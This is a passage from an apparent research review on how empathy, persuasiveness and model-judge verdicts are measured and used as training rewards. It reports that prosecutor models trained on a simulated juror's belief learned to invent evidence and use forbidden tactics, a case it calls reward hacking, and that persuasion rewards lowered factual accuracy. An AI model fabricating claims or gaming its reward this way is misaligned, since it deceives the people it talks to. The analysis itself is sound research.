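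C's rule about disclaimers is better evidence than a general account of priorities because it can be tested. Jafari and colleagues have released the data, so anyone could check whether C's few higher marks went to replies that included a reminder that the writer is an AI. Even if they did, the disagreement may come partly from the rubric. It reserves a 4 for replies that clearly state the AI's role, and gives a 2 to those that have no disclaimer and also overstep into diagnosis or treatment. A reply that recommends a doctor but has no disclaimer fits neither description. The psychiatrists would probably agree almost perfectly if they answered yes or no to whether a reply includes the reminder and, separately, whether it recommends a doctor. They could still disagree about how much a missing reminder matters, but developers who use rubric scores as rewards have to settle those weights anyway.

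Clinicians can agree on how well a chatbot responds to suicide risk when the questions are specific. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) gave clinicians a 30-item form about behaviours such as asking directly about suicidal thoughts or providing crisis resources. Three of six clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, and all three gave the same rating in 75% of cases.

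The clinicians who produced that result all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the rubric, and they received training beforehand and feedback along the way. When a clinician judged that a conversation contained no risk, four of the five ratings were filled in automatically, which makes agreement easier. Jafari and colleagues would call some of this agreement conformity, and they kept their own training short to avoid it. The high alpha shows that clinicians can learn to apply one standard to suicide, but it doesn't show that the standard is right.

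Agreement was low outside Jafari and colleagues' panel too. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning chatbots' replies were, with an ICC of 0.31. Two clinicians' ratings of the same reply correlated at 0.41, while a model judge's correlated with a clinician's at 0.49. By the square-root rule, a perfect judge of the clinicians' shared opinion could have reached 0.64, so the model had room to improve even though it agreed with clinicians more closely than they agreed with each other.

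A panel of that size could test the claim about philosophies if experts declared their outlook before rating, as Jafari and colleagues recommend. With ten psychiatrists from each school, researchers could check whether members of a school agree with each other more than with outsiders, and whether they repeat their own choices a month later. If they do both, the disagreement contains information that a developer could use. If psychiatrists disagree as much within a school as between schools, the philosophies explain little. So far, Jafari and colleagues have shown that disagreement between experts can be large and systematic, but not that it comes from their philosophies.

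### Agreeing with the user

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied a behaviour that can feel like empathy. They sorted the content of supportive replies into three groups: Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. Suppose the man who lost his job adds that his manager got rid of him out of spite. A reply soothes if it says that this must hurt after eleven years, reframes if it points out that companies often cut whole teams at once, and endorses if it agrees that the manager acted out of spite.

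The researchers had GPT-5.6 answer each of 2,991 Reddit posts once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two model judges scored the replies. Both roles made the replies more soothing. As a friend, the model endorsed more than it did by default (by 0.21 standard deviations) and reframed slightly less, while as a therapist it reframed more and endorsed slightly less.

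The study tested whether ordinary people notice by having 94 American adults rate 90 of the replies, with about three people rating each. Two annotators from a university counselling programme had independently rated 60 of the same replies.

| | Experts with each other (kappa) | One lay rater (ICC) | Lay majority spotted it when both experts did | Lay majority left it unmarked when both experts did |
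|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.29 | 86% | 59% |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.27 | 67% | 80% |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% | 86% |

The 60% is 18 out of 30 instances, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. An instance is one kind of endorsement in one reply, such as agreeing about the cause of a problem or about who was to blame, so a reply could contain more than one. The expert judgements used as the standard are also less reliable than they may sound, since the two annotators' kappa for Endorse was only 0.40. The 30 instances are the ones on which they happened to agree.

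The figures suggest that users can see endorsement, though unreliably, contrary to the paper's title. The agreement between average lay ratings and average expert ratings was 0.41. Given single-rater reliabilities of 0.08 for lay people and 0.40 for experts, random error alone should limit that agreement to about 0.34. The two numbers are too imprecise to distinguish, but they give no obvious sign that lay raters systematically miss endorsement. If the errors are random, averaging about twelve lay raters would raise the reliability to 0.5. Ordinary preference data usually has only one rater per pair, and that rater is not asked about endorsement.

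Lay raters also found the roles about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, the friend role averaged 2.87 and the therapist role 2.78, and the researchers could rule out a difference of half a point. Chi and colleagues take this as a warning that preference ratings miss a behaviour that might worsen distress.

Half a point is a wide margin for a developer. Lay raters also scored how desirable the replies were, giving the friend 2.93 and the therapist 2.67. That difference could be chance, but a real preference of that size, repeated over the many thousands of comparisons in a training run, would push the policy towards agreeing with people. A more direct test would compare replies to the same post and check whether those that endorse more get higher ratings.

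Chi and colleagues acknowledge that endorsement isn't always a fault. The manager may really have acted out of spite, and someone who has suffered an injustice may need to hear that. The researchers didn't measure what happened to people after they read a reply, so the harm remains a hypothesis.

### Whether it did any good

One of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study observed that a reply telling someone he is doing fine might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. No rater, however well trained, can tell from the text whether a reply will have that effect, so researchers have to follow the people who receive the replies.

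Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, did this on a small scale. They built three versions of a WhatsApp chatbot that coached people to exercise. All three used GPT-4o and followed the same plan. One was instructed not to be empathetic, one kept the model's ordinary manner, and one looked for moments such as self-criticism and responded as a health professional might. Thirteen people used the chatbots over six weeks.

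The participants had trouble telling the versions apart and often rated the unempathetic one as more engaging and useful. But their step counts rose more on average with the more empathetic versions, and their intention to follow the advice improved faster. If this pattern is real, training on the participants' ratings would have made the chatbot less empathetic and less effective at getting them to walk more.

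With thirteen people, the result may well not be real. Each person tried different versions at different times, so an illness, a holiday or good weather could shift the averages. The design is more valuable than the result, because the study collected ratings and outcomes from the same people. A trial with several hundred participants could show whether the replies people rate highest also help them most.

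## Persuasiveness: rated appeal and measured change of mind

An argument can change someone's mind in minutes, whereas it may take weeks to find out whether a comforting reply helped. Developers who want a model to persuade can therefore measure how much its arguments change people's opinions and reward that, instead of asking raters which argument sounds more convincing.

### The answer she would have given

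Suppose a woman rates her support for a new bypass at 40 out of 100, reads an argument for building it, and then rates her support at 46. She might have answered 46 the second time anyway, since people rarely give exactly the same rating twice. The argument's effect on her is the difference between her second rating and the rating she would have given at that moment without reading it. Nobody can observe that hypothetical rating. Researchers also can't cleanly compare two arguments by showing her both, because reading the first may change how she responds to the second.

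Experimenters get round this by randomly assigning people to different texts and comparing the group averages. Suppose people's answers drift between two askings with a standard deviation of 15 points, and reading an argument raises everyone's answer by 3 points. Someone who reads it will then move up about 58% of the time, against 50% for someone who reads nothing, so one reader's change is very weak evidence. With 1,000 people in each group, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so an effect of 3 points is easy to detect.

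Two arguments for the same bypass will usually differ by less than that. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* cites 206 estimates from persuasion research, with a median correlation of only 0.11. An experimenter would need about 3,500 readers per bypass argument for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. According to *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, researchers measuring how much messages vary also have to test many of them in one study, because differences between samples can otherwise look like differences between messages.

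Measured opinion seems to be a reasonable guide to which message works better, though it is not the same as behaviour. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compared results across 317 studies and found that messages' relative effectiveness was much the same for attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

A change of mind is therefore a noisy label, but random assignment keeps most of the noise from favouring any particular text. Ratings may be less noisy but still reward a quality other than persuasiveness.

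### Do convincing messages convince?

Health agencies and advertisers have long pretested messages by asking people how persuasive they find them. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe checked this practice in a 2018 review of 151 pairs of messages with both ratings and measured effects. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance.

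Some of the misses may come from error in the measured effects rather than from the raters. If one message truly moves opinion a tenth of a standard deviation further than another, and 100 people read each, the weaker message will come out ahead about a quarter of the time by chance. Even perfect raters would then match the measured result in only 76% of pairs. On those assumptions, a score of 58% would mean that raters pick the truly better message about 65% of the time, which is still poor.

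*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, found a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of a message and their attitudes, after a correction for measurement error. O'Keefe objects that correlations like this compare people, whereas choosing between messages requires comparing messages. Smokers who already plan to quit may rate every anti-smoking advert highly and then quit, while smokers with no such plan rate them all poorly and keep smoking. Their ratings would correlate with their behaviour even if no advert had any effect. When O'Keefe compared the ranking of messages by rating with their ranking by effect, the average correlation across 35 studies was about zero.

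This objection is weaker for pairwise preferences, because the same rater judges both replies and her general readiness to be persuaded cancels out. But the developer still has to assume that the reply the rater prefers would change more minds, and the comparisons between messages give little support for that assumption.

*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports two pretests in which people rated several short COVID-19 messages as more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then showed four of the messages to separate groups. All four raised people's intention to follow public health guidance compared with seeing no message, but despite their higher ratings, none consistently raised it more than a standard public health message did. One that appealed to reciprocity did better than the standard message at first, but not when the researchers repeated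 the test about two weeks later.

Expertise doesn't reliably help people predict which messages will persuade. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that people who work in politics predicted the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues no better than laypeople. In the *American Political Science Review*, Hewitt, Broockman and Coppock analysed a complete archive of advertising experiments and also found it difficult to predict which political adverts would persuade. However, academics and practitioners did beat laypeople in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, in which 1,034 people forecast the effects of seven messages about masks. The forecasts correlated with the results, although every group overestimated the effects. This study tested far fewer messages and covered only one behaviour, so the study of 172 messages probably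 deserves more weight.

Researchers still train models on rated persuasiveness. In *Dancing in Chains* (He, Lyu and Fung, 2026), a model learned to write authors' replies to peer reviewers. An earlier version of the model scored each draft for persuasiveness, clarity and use of evidence, and those scores formed part of the reward. The reward did not depend on whether a reviewer had changed their verdict.

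### Eight models on ChangeMyView

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested model judges against real changes of mind. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes it. The researchers matched 3,016 replies that had won a delta with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight models read each reply separately, playing the part of the poster, and decided whether it changed their view.

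Half of the replies had succeeded, so a coin flip would be right 50% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right about 59% of the time (a kappa of 0.18), and the weakest, GPT-4o-mini, about 54% (0.08). A developer who used GPT-5.5's verdicts to pick the successful reply in each pair, and broke ties with a coin flip, would also be right about 59% of the time.

The deltas limit how well any judge could do. Each one records a single person's reaction, and a reply without a delta may have gone unread or may have changed the poster's mind only after further discussion. Chen and colleagues did not ask other people to guess which replies had received deltas, so their result doesn't show that human judges would do better.

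The models agreed with each other much more than with the posters. Random error in the deltas or a bias shared by the models could produce that pattern. The textual cues suggest at least some bias. Posters were more likely to award a delta to a reply that used different vocabulary from their own post, while the models favoured replies with similar vocabulary. Purely emotional appeals succeeded with 42% of posters but with only 24% of the models on average, though that comparison uses only about 60 replies. Both people and models favoured longer replies, so the preference for length that developers often try to remove from judges was partly accurate here.

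The wording of the task mattered more than the choice of model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies when it played the poster, but only about 20% when it judged as an observer whether the poster would change his mind. It was wrong about 46% of the time in both roles. A judge's overall acceptance rate is evidently a poor measure of how persuasive the replies are.

### Rewarding measured opinion

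Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, built a reward model from measured opinions instead of ratings. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They reported their agreement with a set of statements from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

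The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, using 56,283 of these conversations, to predict the participant's opinion from the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least twelve candidate replies, and the reward model chose the one it predicted would persuade most. This is best-of-*n* sampling, so the persuading model did not change.

Such a reward model could easily learn to recognise persuadable people instead of persuasive replies, because participants help to write the conversations. Someone who is open to persuasion may ask friendlier questions, and the model could use those to predict a large change of mind. The filter removes most of this problem. All twelve candidates continue the same conversation with the same person, so whatever the model has inferred about that person affects all twelve scores about equally.

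The filter mainly helped weaker persuaders. It added 2.3 percentage points to the persuasive effect of two open Llama models and raised the smaller one from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points to models that AI companies had already trained heavily. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models write more uniform replies, which would give the filter less to choose from. The gains come from comparisons between randomised groups, so they are good evidence that a model can learn something useful from tens of thousands of individually noisy outcomes.

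They do not show that a reward model trained on outcomes works better than one trained on ratings would. To find out, researchers would have to train a second reward model on raters' opinions of the same conversations and test both models as filters on new participants.

Factual accuracy usually fell as persuasion rose. The researchers used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

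| Comparison | Change in persuasive effect (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models with the reward model's choices, against without | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama models trained to imitate persuasive conversations, against without | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025, against August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The most persuasive prompt was an instruction to focus on facts and evidence. With it, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The researchers also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would produce about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average condition had under six, with 16% inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims per conversation instead of about one.

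Hackenburg and colleagues think the falsehoods are more likely a by-product of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds. Across conditions, inaccurate claims added no persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. In a separate test, they told the large Llama model to fabricate information, and it became no more persuasive. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which weakens the test. Whether or not falsehoods help persuade people, a reward for opinion change does not reward the model for checking its facts.

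In the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on opinions remained a month later. A reward based on opinions at the end of the conversation therefore includes a lot of change that will fade.

### A prosecutor and a juror

Experiments with people are even slower than ratings, so researchers have begun to use simulated listeners. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, turned trials from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913 into a game. A small language model plays the prosecutor and receives a numbered list of evidence. A larger model plays the juror, who cannot see the list. After each of three speeches, the juror states a probability that the defendant is guilty, and the prosecutor's reward is

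reward = final belief − starting belief

plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The researchers trained the prosecutors with the group-based method that DeepSeek used.

The "stubborn" juror was instructed to be sceptical and began 10% sure of guilt. Training raised the average shift in the juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the four-billion-parameter prosecutor, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the eight-billion-parameter one. The largest possible shift was 0.90, and the juror ended up about 96% sure of guilt on average. Fabricated claims also became more frequent, rising from about one per game to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, the trained prosecutor invented a handwritten note and "a public-house surveillance video".

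The prompt had told the prosecutor to be honest, but the reward did not directly depend on whether it was. Across 8,800 games, the tactics most strongly associated with larger shifts included misrepresentation, invented evidence and attempts to dictate the juror's belief, but also ordinary logical argument. The training could therefore favour whichever of these tactics the prosecutor could use most easily.

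The juror's prompt probably made invention easier. It said that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever the prosecutor revealed was "always true", and the juror had no record to check. A human juror would at least have wondered about the video, so the size of the increase may not carry over to people. The problem remains with human listeners, though, since accuracy also fell in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

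The reward was the juror's stated belief, and the prosecutors became better at changing it, so more accurate measurement would not have helped. This is a borderline case of reward hacking because persuasion did improve, but the developer also wanted honesty and had left it out of the reward. A valid measure of persuasion can still be a bad objective for a model that talks to people.

### Paying for honesty

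Wei and colleagues first tried to reduce misconduct by listing permitted and forbidden tactics in the prompt. In some versions, they also trained the prosecutors on 614 games without any forbidden tactics. Both steps reduced misconduct at the start, but the prosecutors soon returned to forbidden tactics when training rewarded only belief. Some wrote in their reasoning that a tactic was forbidden and then used it.

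Teaching the prosecutor to recognise fabrications did no better. Ordinary training had made it worse at recognising them, so some of its own fabrications may have been mistakes rather than lies. After extra training, it identified fabricated claims almost perfectly but used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

A penalty worked better. A model acting as auditor checked each game for eleven forbidden tactics, and each one it found cost the prosecutor 0.3, a third of the largest possible gain in belief:

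reward = final belief − starting belief − 0.3 × number of forbidden tactics used

This cut forbidden tactics by more than half. The best results came from combining the penalty with the list of tactics and clean example games written by GPT-5.4-mini, which reduced forbidden tactics by 72% for the smaller prosecutor and 61% for the larger. However, persuasion improved less. With the penalty and the list but no example games, the shift in belief grew by only about 27%, whereas training on belief alone had increased it by 76% for the smaller prosecutor and more than doubled it for the larger.

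Most of the improvement came from a reduction in coercion, such as telling the juror what to believe. Distortion proved harder to remove, perhaps partly because the penalty counts invented evidence as one tactic, however many items the prosecutor invents. A prosecutor who has made up one witness can therefore add five more without increasing the penalty. Penalising each false claim separately would discourage this.

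The auditor was also the same model as the juror, and the researchers used it both to set the penalty and to measure the result. Human annotators agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 games (a kappa of 0.81), but they saw the verdicts before giving their own, which tends to raise agreement. None of the 30 games came from prosecutors trained on belief alone, so the figure of six fabrications per game depends on the auditor's count. The invented video leaves little doubt that fabrication occurred, but the exact number is less certain.

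Outside the game, an auditor would have no numbered list of evidence and would need something like Hackenburg and colleagues' fact-checker. The persuading model could then benefit from any kind of false claim that the checker tended to miss.

### How far a simulated listener stands in for people

Researchers are also making the reward from simulated listeners more detailed. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, put three yes-or-no questions to the listener after every turn and rewarded the persuader for increases in the probability of "yes". Their persuader won full acceptance in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best version without the turn-by-turn reward. None of the questions is about whether the persuader told the truth. One is whether the listener has become more open to the proposal, and another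 is whether the persuader is persuasive, so the reward mixes a simulated change of mind with a simulated rating.

The 52.5% is a language model's acceptance rate. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated listeners with people who reported their belief after each message from GPT-5. About half of the people barely changed their belief. The others changed theirs considerably early on, then moved part of the way back. Listeners made by simply prompting a language model did not reproduce these patterns. A listener with an explicit network of related beliefs, updated after each message, came closer. It scored 81 out of 100 for human likeness, against 80 for real people and 65 for the plainly prompted listener.

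Those scores came from a model judge, so they measure what GPT-5.4 rates as human. More importantly for training, Moore and colleagues also found that a naive persuader moved the prompted listener slightly towards its position and the structured listener slightly away from it. The ranking of leading models as persuaders also depended on the choice of listener. A developer who switches simulated listeners may therefore reward different arguments.

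The difference could matter for appeals to credibility. Moore and colleagues found that people's views shifted less when the persuader relied more on authority or experience, both in their own small sample and in an earlier set of 750 debates. On ChangeMyView, models accepted arguments that included such appeals more often than the posters did. A persuader trained against a model listener might learn to cite credentials that do little to persuade real readers, or even put them off.

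Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, the source of the Old Bailey cases, found another difference. Large models roughly follow Bayes' rule by default, while people often depart from it. One equation for such departures raises the prior odds and the strength of the evidence to separate powers:

new odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

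With both powers at 1, this is Bayes' rule. A juror who begins at 10% and hears evidence nine times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if innocent moves to 50%. If β is 0.5, the juror underreacts to the evidence and moves to 25%. Cheng and colleagues trained small models to persuade listeners with a range of such rules. These models produced 2.5% to 12% more belief change than models trained only against Bayesian listeners, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini.

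Varied listeners may well represent people better, but they would not have stopped the prosecutor from inventing evidence. Without access to the record, a juror who underreacts to a false witness still changes their mind in the direction that earns the reward.

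## Language models as judges

A simulated juror reports how far a speech changed its own belief, whereas a model judge assesses replies written for someone else. Careful procedure removes some of the faults that model judges showed with jokes and supportive replies, but repeating the judgement does not remove the rest.

### From prompt to verdict

To compare the two replies to the man who lost his job, a developer can give a language model his message and both replies, name the quality to judge, and ask for a short explanation followed by a letter, A or B. Alternatively, the developer can show the model one reply and ask it to score that reply from 1 to 5. Comparing two replies avoids the clustered scores that made single ratings of jokes less useful, but the verdict may depend on which reply comes first.

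Developers often run each comparison twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping a verdict if it is the same both times and recording a tie otherwise. On 1,120 pairs of answers in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts 25% of the time when the order was reversed, a small Qwen model 44% and an older Llama model 76%.

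A verdict that flips when the replies are swapped is almost no evidence of which reply is better. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges with a benchmark's reference answers. Their original verdicts matched the reference on 60–69% of the pairs where the verdict survived a swap, but on only 47–51% of the pairs where it flipped, which is no better than guessing. Recording the flipped pairs as ties should therefore lose very little information. Yet in *Judging the Judges* (2026), swapping lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 percentage points on a benchmark where one reply is clearly better, and the paper concludes that swapping discarded correct verdicts. Part of that loss may come from the scoring. If 16% of verdicts flip and half of those were right by luck, turning them all into ties lowers accuracy by eight points on a benchmark that counts ties as misses, even though the judge is no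 worse. For training, a tie is probably still better than the alternative, which is a random label.

The direction of the bias varies too. When GPT-4o-mini compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), 300 of its verdicts clearly followed position, and 273 of those favoured the second summary. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model favoured the first reply on 21 of 29 questions. A developer therefore can't safely use the bias measured on one task to correct a judge's verdicts on another. Warning the judge isn't enough either. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges still favoured the reply labelled A when the prompt warned them against bias.

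Order also affects judges that score one reply at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes choosing among written descriptions of each score as answering a multiple-choice question. Changing the order of the descriptions changed which reply came top on 15% to 41% of prompts. A similar remedy is to present the descriptions in several balanced orders and combine the results.

Developers also repeat the same prompt several times and average the results, because a model usually chooses each word partly at random. Averaging reduces that random error, but not a preference that appears in every run. Developers can instead set the randomness to zero, which makes the judge give nearly the same verdict each time. This leaves little to average, but it doesn't make the verdict more accurate.

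A judge's verdict can also depend on how the developer words the instructions. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests this with 880 items, each judged under two differently worded instructions for the same decision. Verdicts may change even when the prompt is identical, so the comparison needs a baseline. Suppose a judge changes 6% of its verdicts when the prompt stays the same and 10% when the wording changes. Only about four percentage points are then due to the wording. Averaging over several wordings would reduce this part of the error, but repeated runs with a single wording would not.

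### Agreeing with itself, with other judges and with people

*JudgeSense* is designed to measure stability separately from correctness, so a judge that is wrong on every item still gets a perfect score if it gives the same answers under both wordings. Agreement between judges doesn't prove them right either, since they may share a bias.

In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026) had language models write vignettes describing fictional patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. For the "full" version, the writing model received statements typical of such patients and a map of how the patient's symptoms reinforce one another. For the "basic" version, it received only details such as age, occupation and type of trauma. Two doctors trained in this kind of case description rated 330 vignettes, as did three model judges.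 Their ratings included clarity, on a scale from 1 to 3.

| Rater | Clarity, full version | Clarity, basic version |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 2.90 | 2.35 |
| Doctor 2 | 2.87 | 2.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.67 | 2.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.75 | 2.99 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.81 | 2.98 |

On a chance-corrected scale, agreement was 0.97 to 0.98 among the three models and 0.95 among the doctors, but only 0.69 to 0.79 between a doctor and a model. The two groups also ranked the versions in opposite orders. A developer who saw only the agreement among models could have trusted them without knowing that they disagreed with the doctors.

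Some of that near-perfect agreement comes from generous scoring. The models gave the basic vignettes almost nothing but 3s, so a program that always printed "3" would have agreed with them nearly as well. Oren and colleagues used a statistic that stays high when almost all the scores are the same, whereas kappa can fall sharply. The evidence that the models preferred the basic version is also weaker than the evidence that they missed its faults. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored a much larger set, its averages were 2.98 for the full version and 2.99 for the basic one.

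The doctors' preparation probably does not explain why they disagreed with the models. They had practised together and settled their disagreements with the researchers beforehand, but 100 licensed clinicians who had not done so also rated the full version clearer, at 2.68 against 1.58 for the basic version. The models' scores therefore seem to leave out something that clinicians notice. Oren and colleagues think that the models gave higher scores to simple, fluent prose. If so, the models may have rated how easy the text was to read, while the clinicians rated how easy it was to understand the patient's condition.

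People and models agreed more when the questions were more specific. For each of 150 vignettes, two clinical raters and two of the models marked which of 20 causal links, such as avoidance adding to a sense of threat, were present. Agreement between people and models averaged 0.67, slightly higher than the 0.63 between the two clinical raters.

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, found a similar division when they looked for a judge to train a model that predicts the next line of a conversation. They worked extensively on the prompt, but the ratings from their best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated with people's ratings at only 0.34 for the intention behind a line and 0.35 for its style. The correlations were above 0.5 for whether the line had the same meaning as the real one and whether it included the same information. They dropped intention and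 style from the reward.

That was sensible, though the comparison used only 50 samples, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6, rather than the measured 0.34. Noise in the human ratings may also explain some of the shortfall. If one person's ratings of intention had a reliability of 0.2, even a perfect judge would correlate with them at only 0.45.

Claude was too expensive to use for training, so Gandhi and colleagues used a much smaller model whose scores correlated with Claude's at more than 0.5. This is weak evidence that the smaller model agrees with people, which only a direct comparison could show. If its scores correlate with Claude's at 0.5, and Claude's correlate with people's at 0.5, the correlation between the smaller model's scores and people's could be anything from −0.5 to 1.

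### Length, formatting and family

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists a preference for longer replies among the standard faults of model judges, even when the extra text is repetitive or irrelevant. But preferring the longer reply isn't always a mistake. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that picking the wordier reply matched 79% of the labels in a dataset labelled by an AI, but only 27% in one labelled using a benchmark's criteria. The datasets also contained different pairs of replies, so the labels may not be the only cause of the gap. Whatever the cause, a fixed penalty for length would help with the second dataset and do harm with the first.

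The evidence on formatting is easier to interpret because people judged the same pairs as the models. In *Judging the Judges*, people preferred the version with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, 57% of the time. Four of the five model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o, at 53%, was close to the human rate. Asking a judge to reason before choosing reduced the bias, but most of it remained. Such a judge could well favour a reply that uses bullet points to comfort the man who lost his job.

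Researchers disagree about whether judges favour their own work. GPT-5 ranked its own jokes first, but another judge did too, so the result is little evidence of bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that a model which gets a hard question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it. It therefore compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer from a similarly capable model.

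*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) instead compares a judge's ranking of its own medical answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, and favoured answers from its own family of models about as much. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges rated selections made by themselves and by other models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave their own selections higher scores, while Grok 4.3 gave its own lower scores. However, the study found no significant self-preference after adjusting for most judges' agreement about which models had selected well.

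These results may be compatible. A full medical answer shows much of its author's style and habits, and a selection probably shows less. The judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* hardly needed to know who had written an answer, so they were probably responding to the text. If a model's standard for a good answer includes beginning with the main risk, for example, the model will write answers that way and reward others that do the same.

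How a judge's bias towards its own model family affects training depends on which replies it compares. In DeepSeek's procedure, every reply in a group comes from the same policy, so a fixed bonus for the judge's own family cancels out. The bonus matters when developers build preference pairs from several models' replies. Even within one group, a judge that scores familiar phrasing higher would favour the reply most like its own writing.

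### Which traits judges reward

Two judges may choose different replies because they rate the replies' traits differently or because they give those traits different weight. Cao and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They collected 50,013 pairs of replies from 17 public datasets and had 21 judges pick a winner in each pair. The judges also compared the replies on 87 traits, such as warmth, rigour and humour, one trait at a time and with each pair shown in both orders.

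When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time about which reply had more of a trait. The researchers call this a hidden consensus, but it depends heavily on a filter. They counted a trait comparison only if both judges gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the order of the replies was swapped, which excluded 78% of the comparisons between judges who disagreed about the winner. They could not filter the overall verdicts this way, because each judge saw the replies in only one order when giving them. When the trait comparisons also used a single order, judges agreed on them about as often (76.5%) as on overall verdicts (76.7%).

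The results for humour, empathy and persuasiveness show how much the filter removes.

| Trait | Agreement between judges who chose different winners | Comparisons in which both gave a stable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Humour | 94.7% | 5.7% |
| Empathy | 89.6% | 5.3% |
| Persuasiveness | 86.1% | 25.3% |

Most pairs probably contained no jokes, which would explain why judges so rarely gave a stable answer about humour. Judges were also asked which reply had *more* humour, and they can agree that a reply contains a joke without agreeing that the joke is funny. The high figures are therefore good evidence that judges can detect these traits when they are obvious, but little evidence of how reliably they can compare two good jokes.

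The researchers next estimated how much weight each judge gave to each trait by predicting its overall verdicts from its trait comparisons. Each judge's weights were stable (reliability above 0.9), but the weights differed considerably between judges (average correlation about 0.6). For example, Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, while the newer Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness. Replacing one judge with another may therefore change which traits the policy learns to prioritise, even if both judges look equally accurate.

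Differences in how judges perceive the traits matter too. A judge's trait comparisons and fitted weights predicted its verdicts 82% of the time. Replacing its trait comparisons with another judge's lowered this to 74%, while replacing its weights lowered it to 80%. The two replacements aren't equally drastic, so the results don't show whether perception or weighting matters more.

Developers can change how much weight a judge gives each trait without retraining it. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's trait comparisons and fitted new weights to part of each dataset's labels. Average agreement with the remaining labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. The gain was about four points when one benchmark, whose labels were unusually easy to predict from style, was excluded. With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting also worked better than fine-tuning for the four judges used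 in that comparison. Reweighting makes a judge follow the labels more closely, including any bias in them.

### Telling a judge that it chose the other reply

Wu secretly swapped people's choices and ran a similar test on fifteen model judges. Each judge compared 200 pairs of replies and explained its choices. In the next message, Wu told the judge it had preferred the other reply ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked it to say more.

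Nine of the fifteen judges accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. The task was fairly easy because the judge could look back at its explanation in the conversation. Wu therefore ran a version in which the judge had given only a letter, with no reasoning. Acceptance rose significantly in four judges, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges still corrected almost every false statement, perhaps by rereading the replies, so not all models have this weakness.

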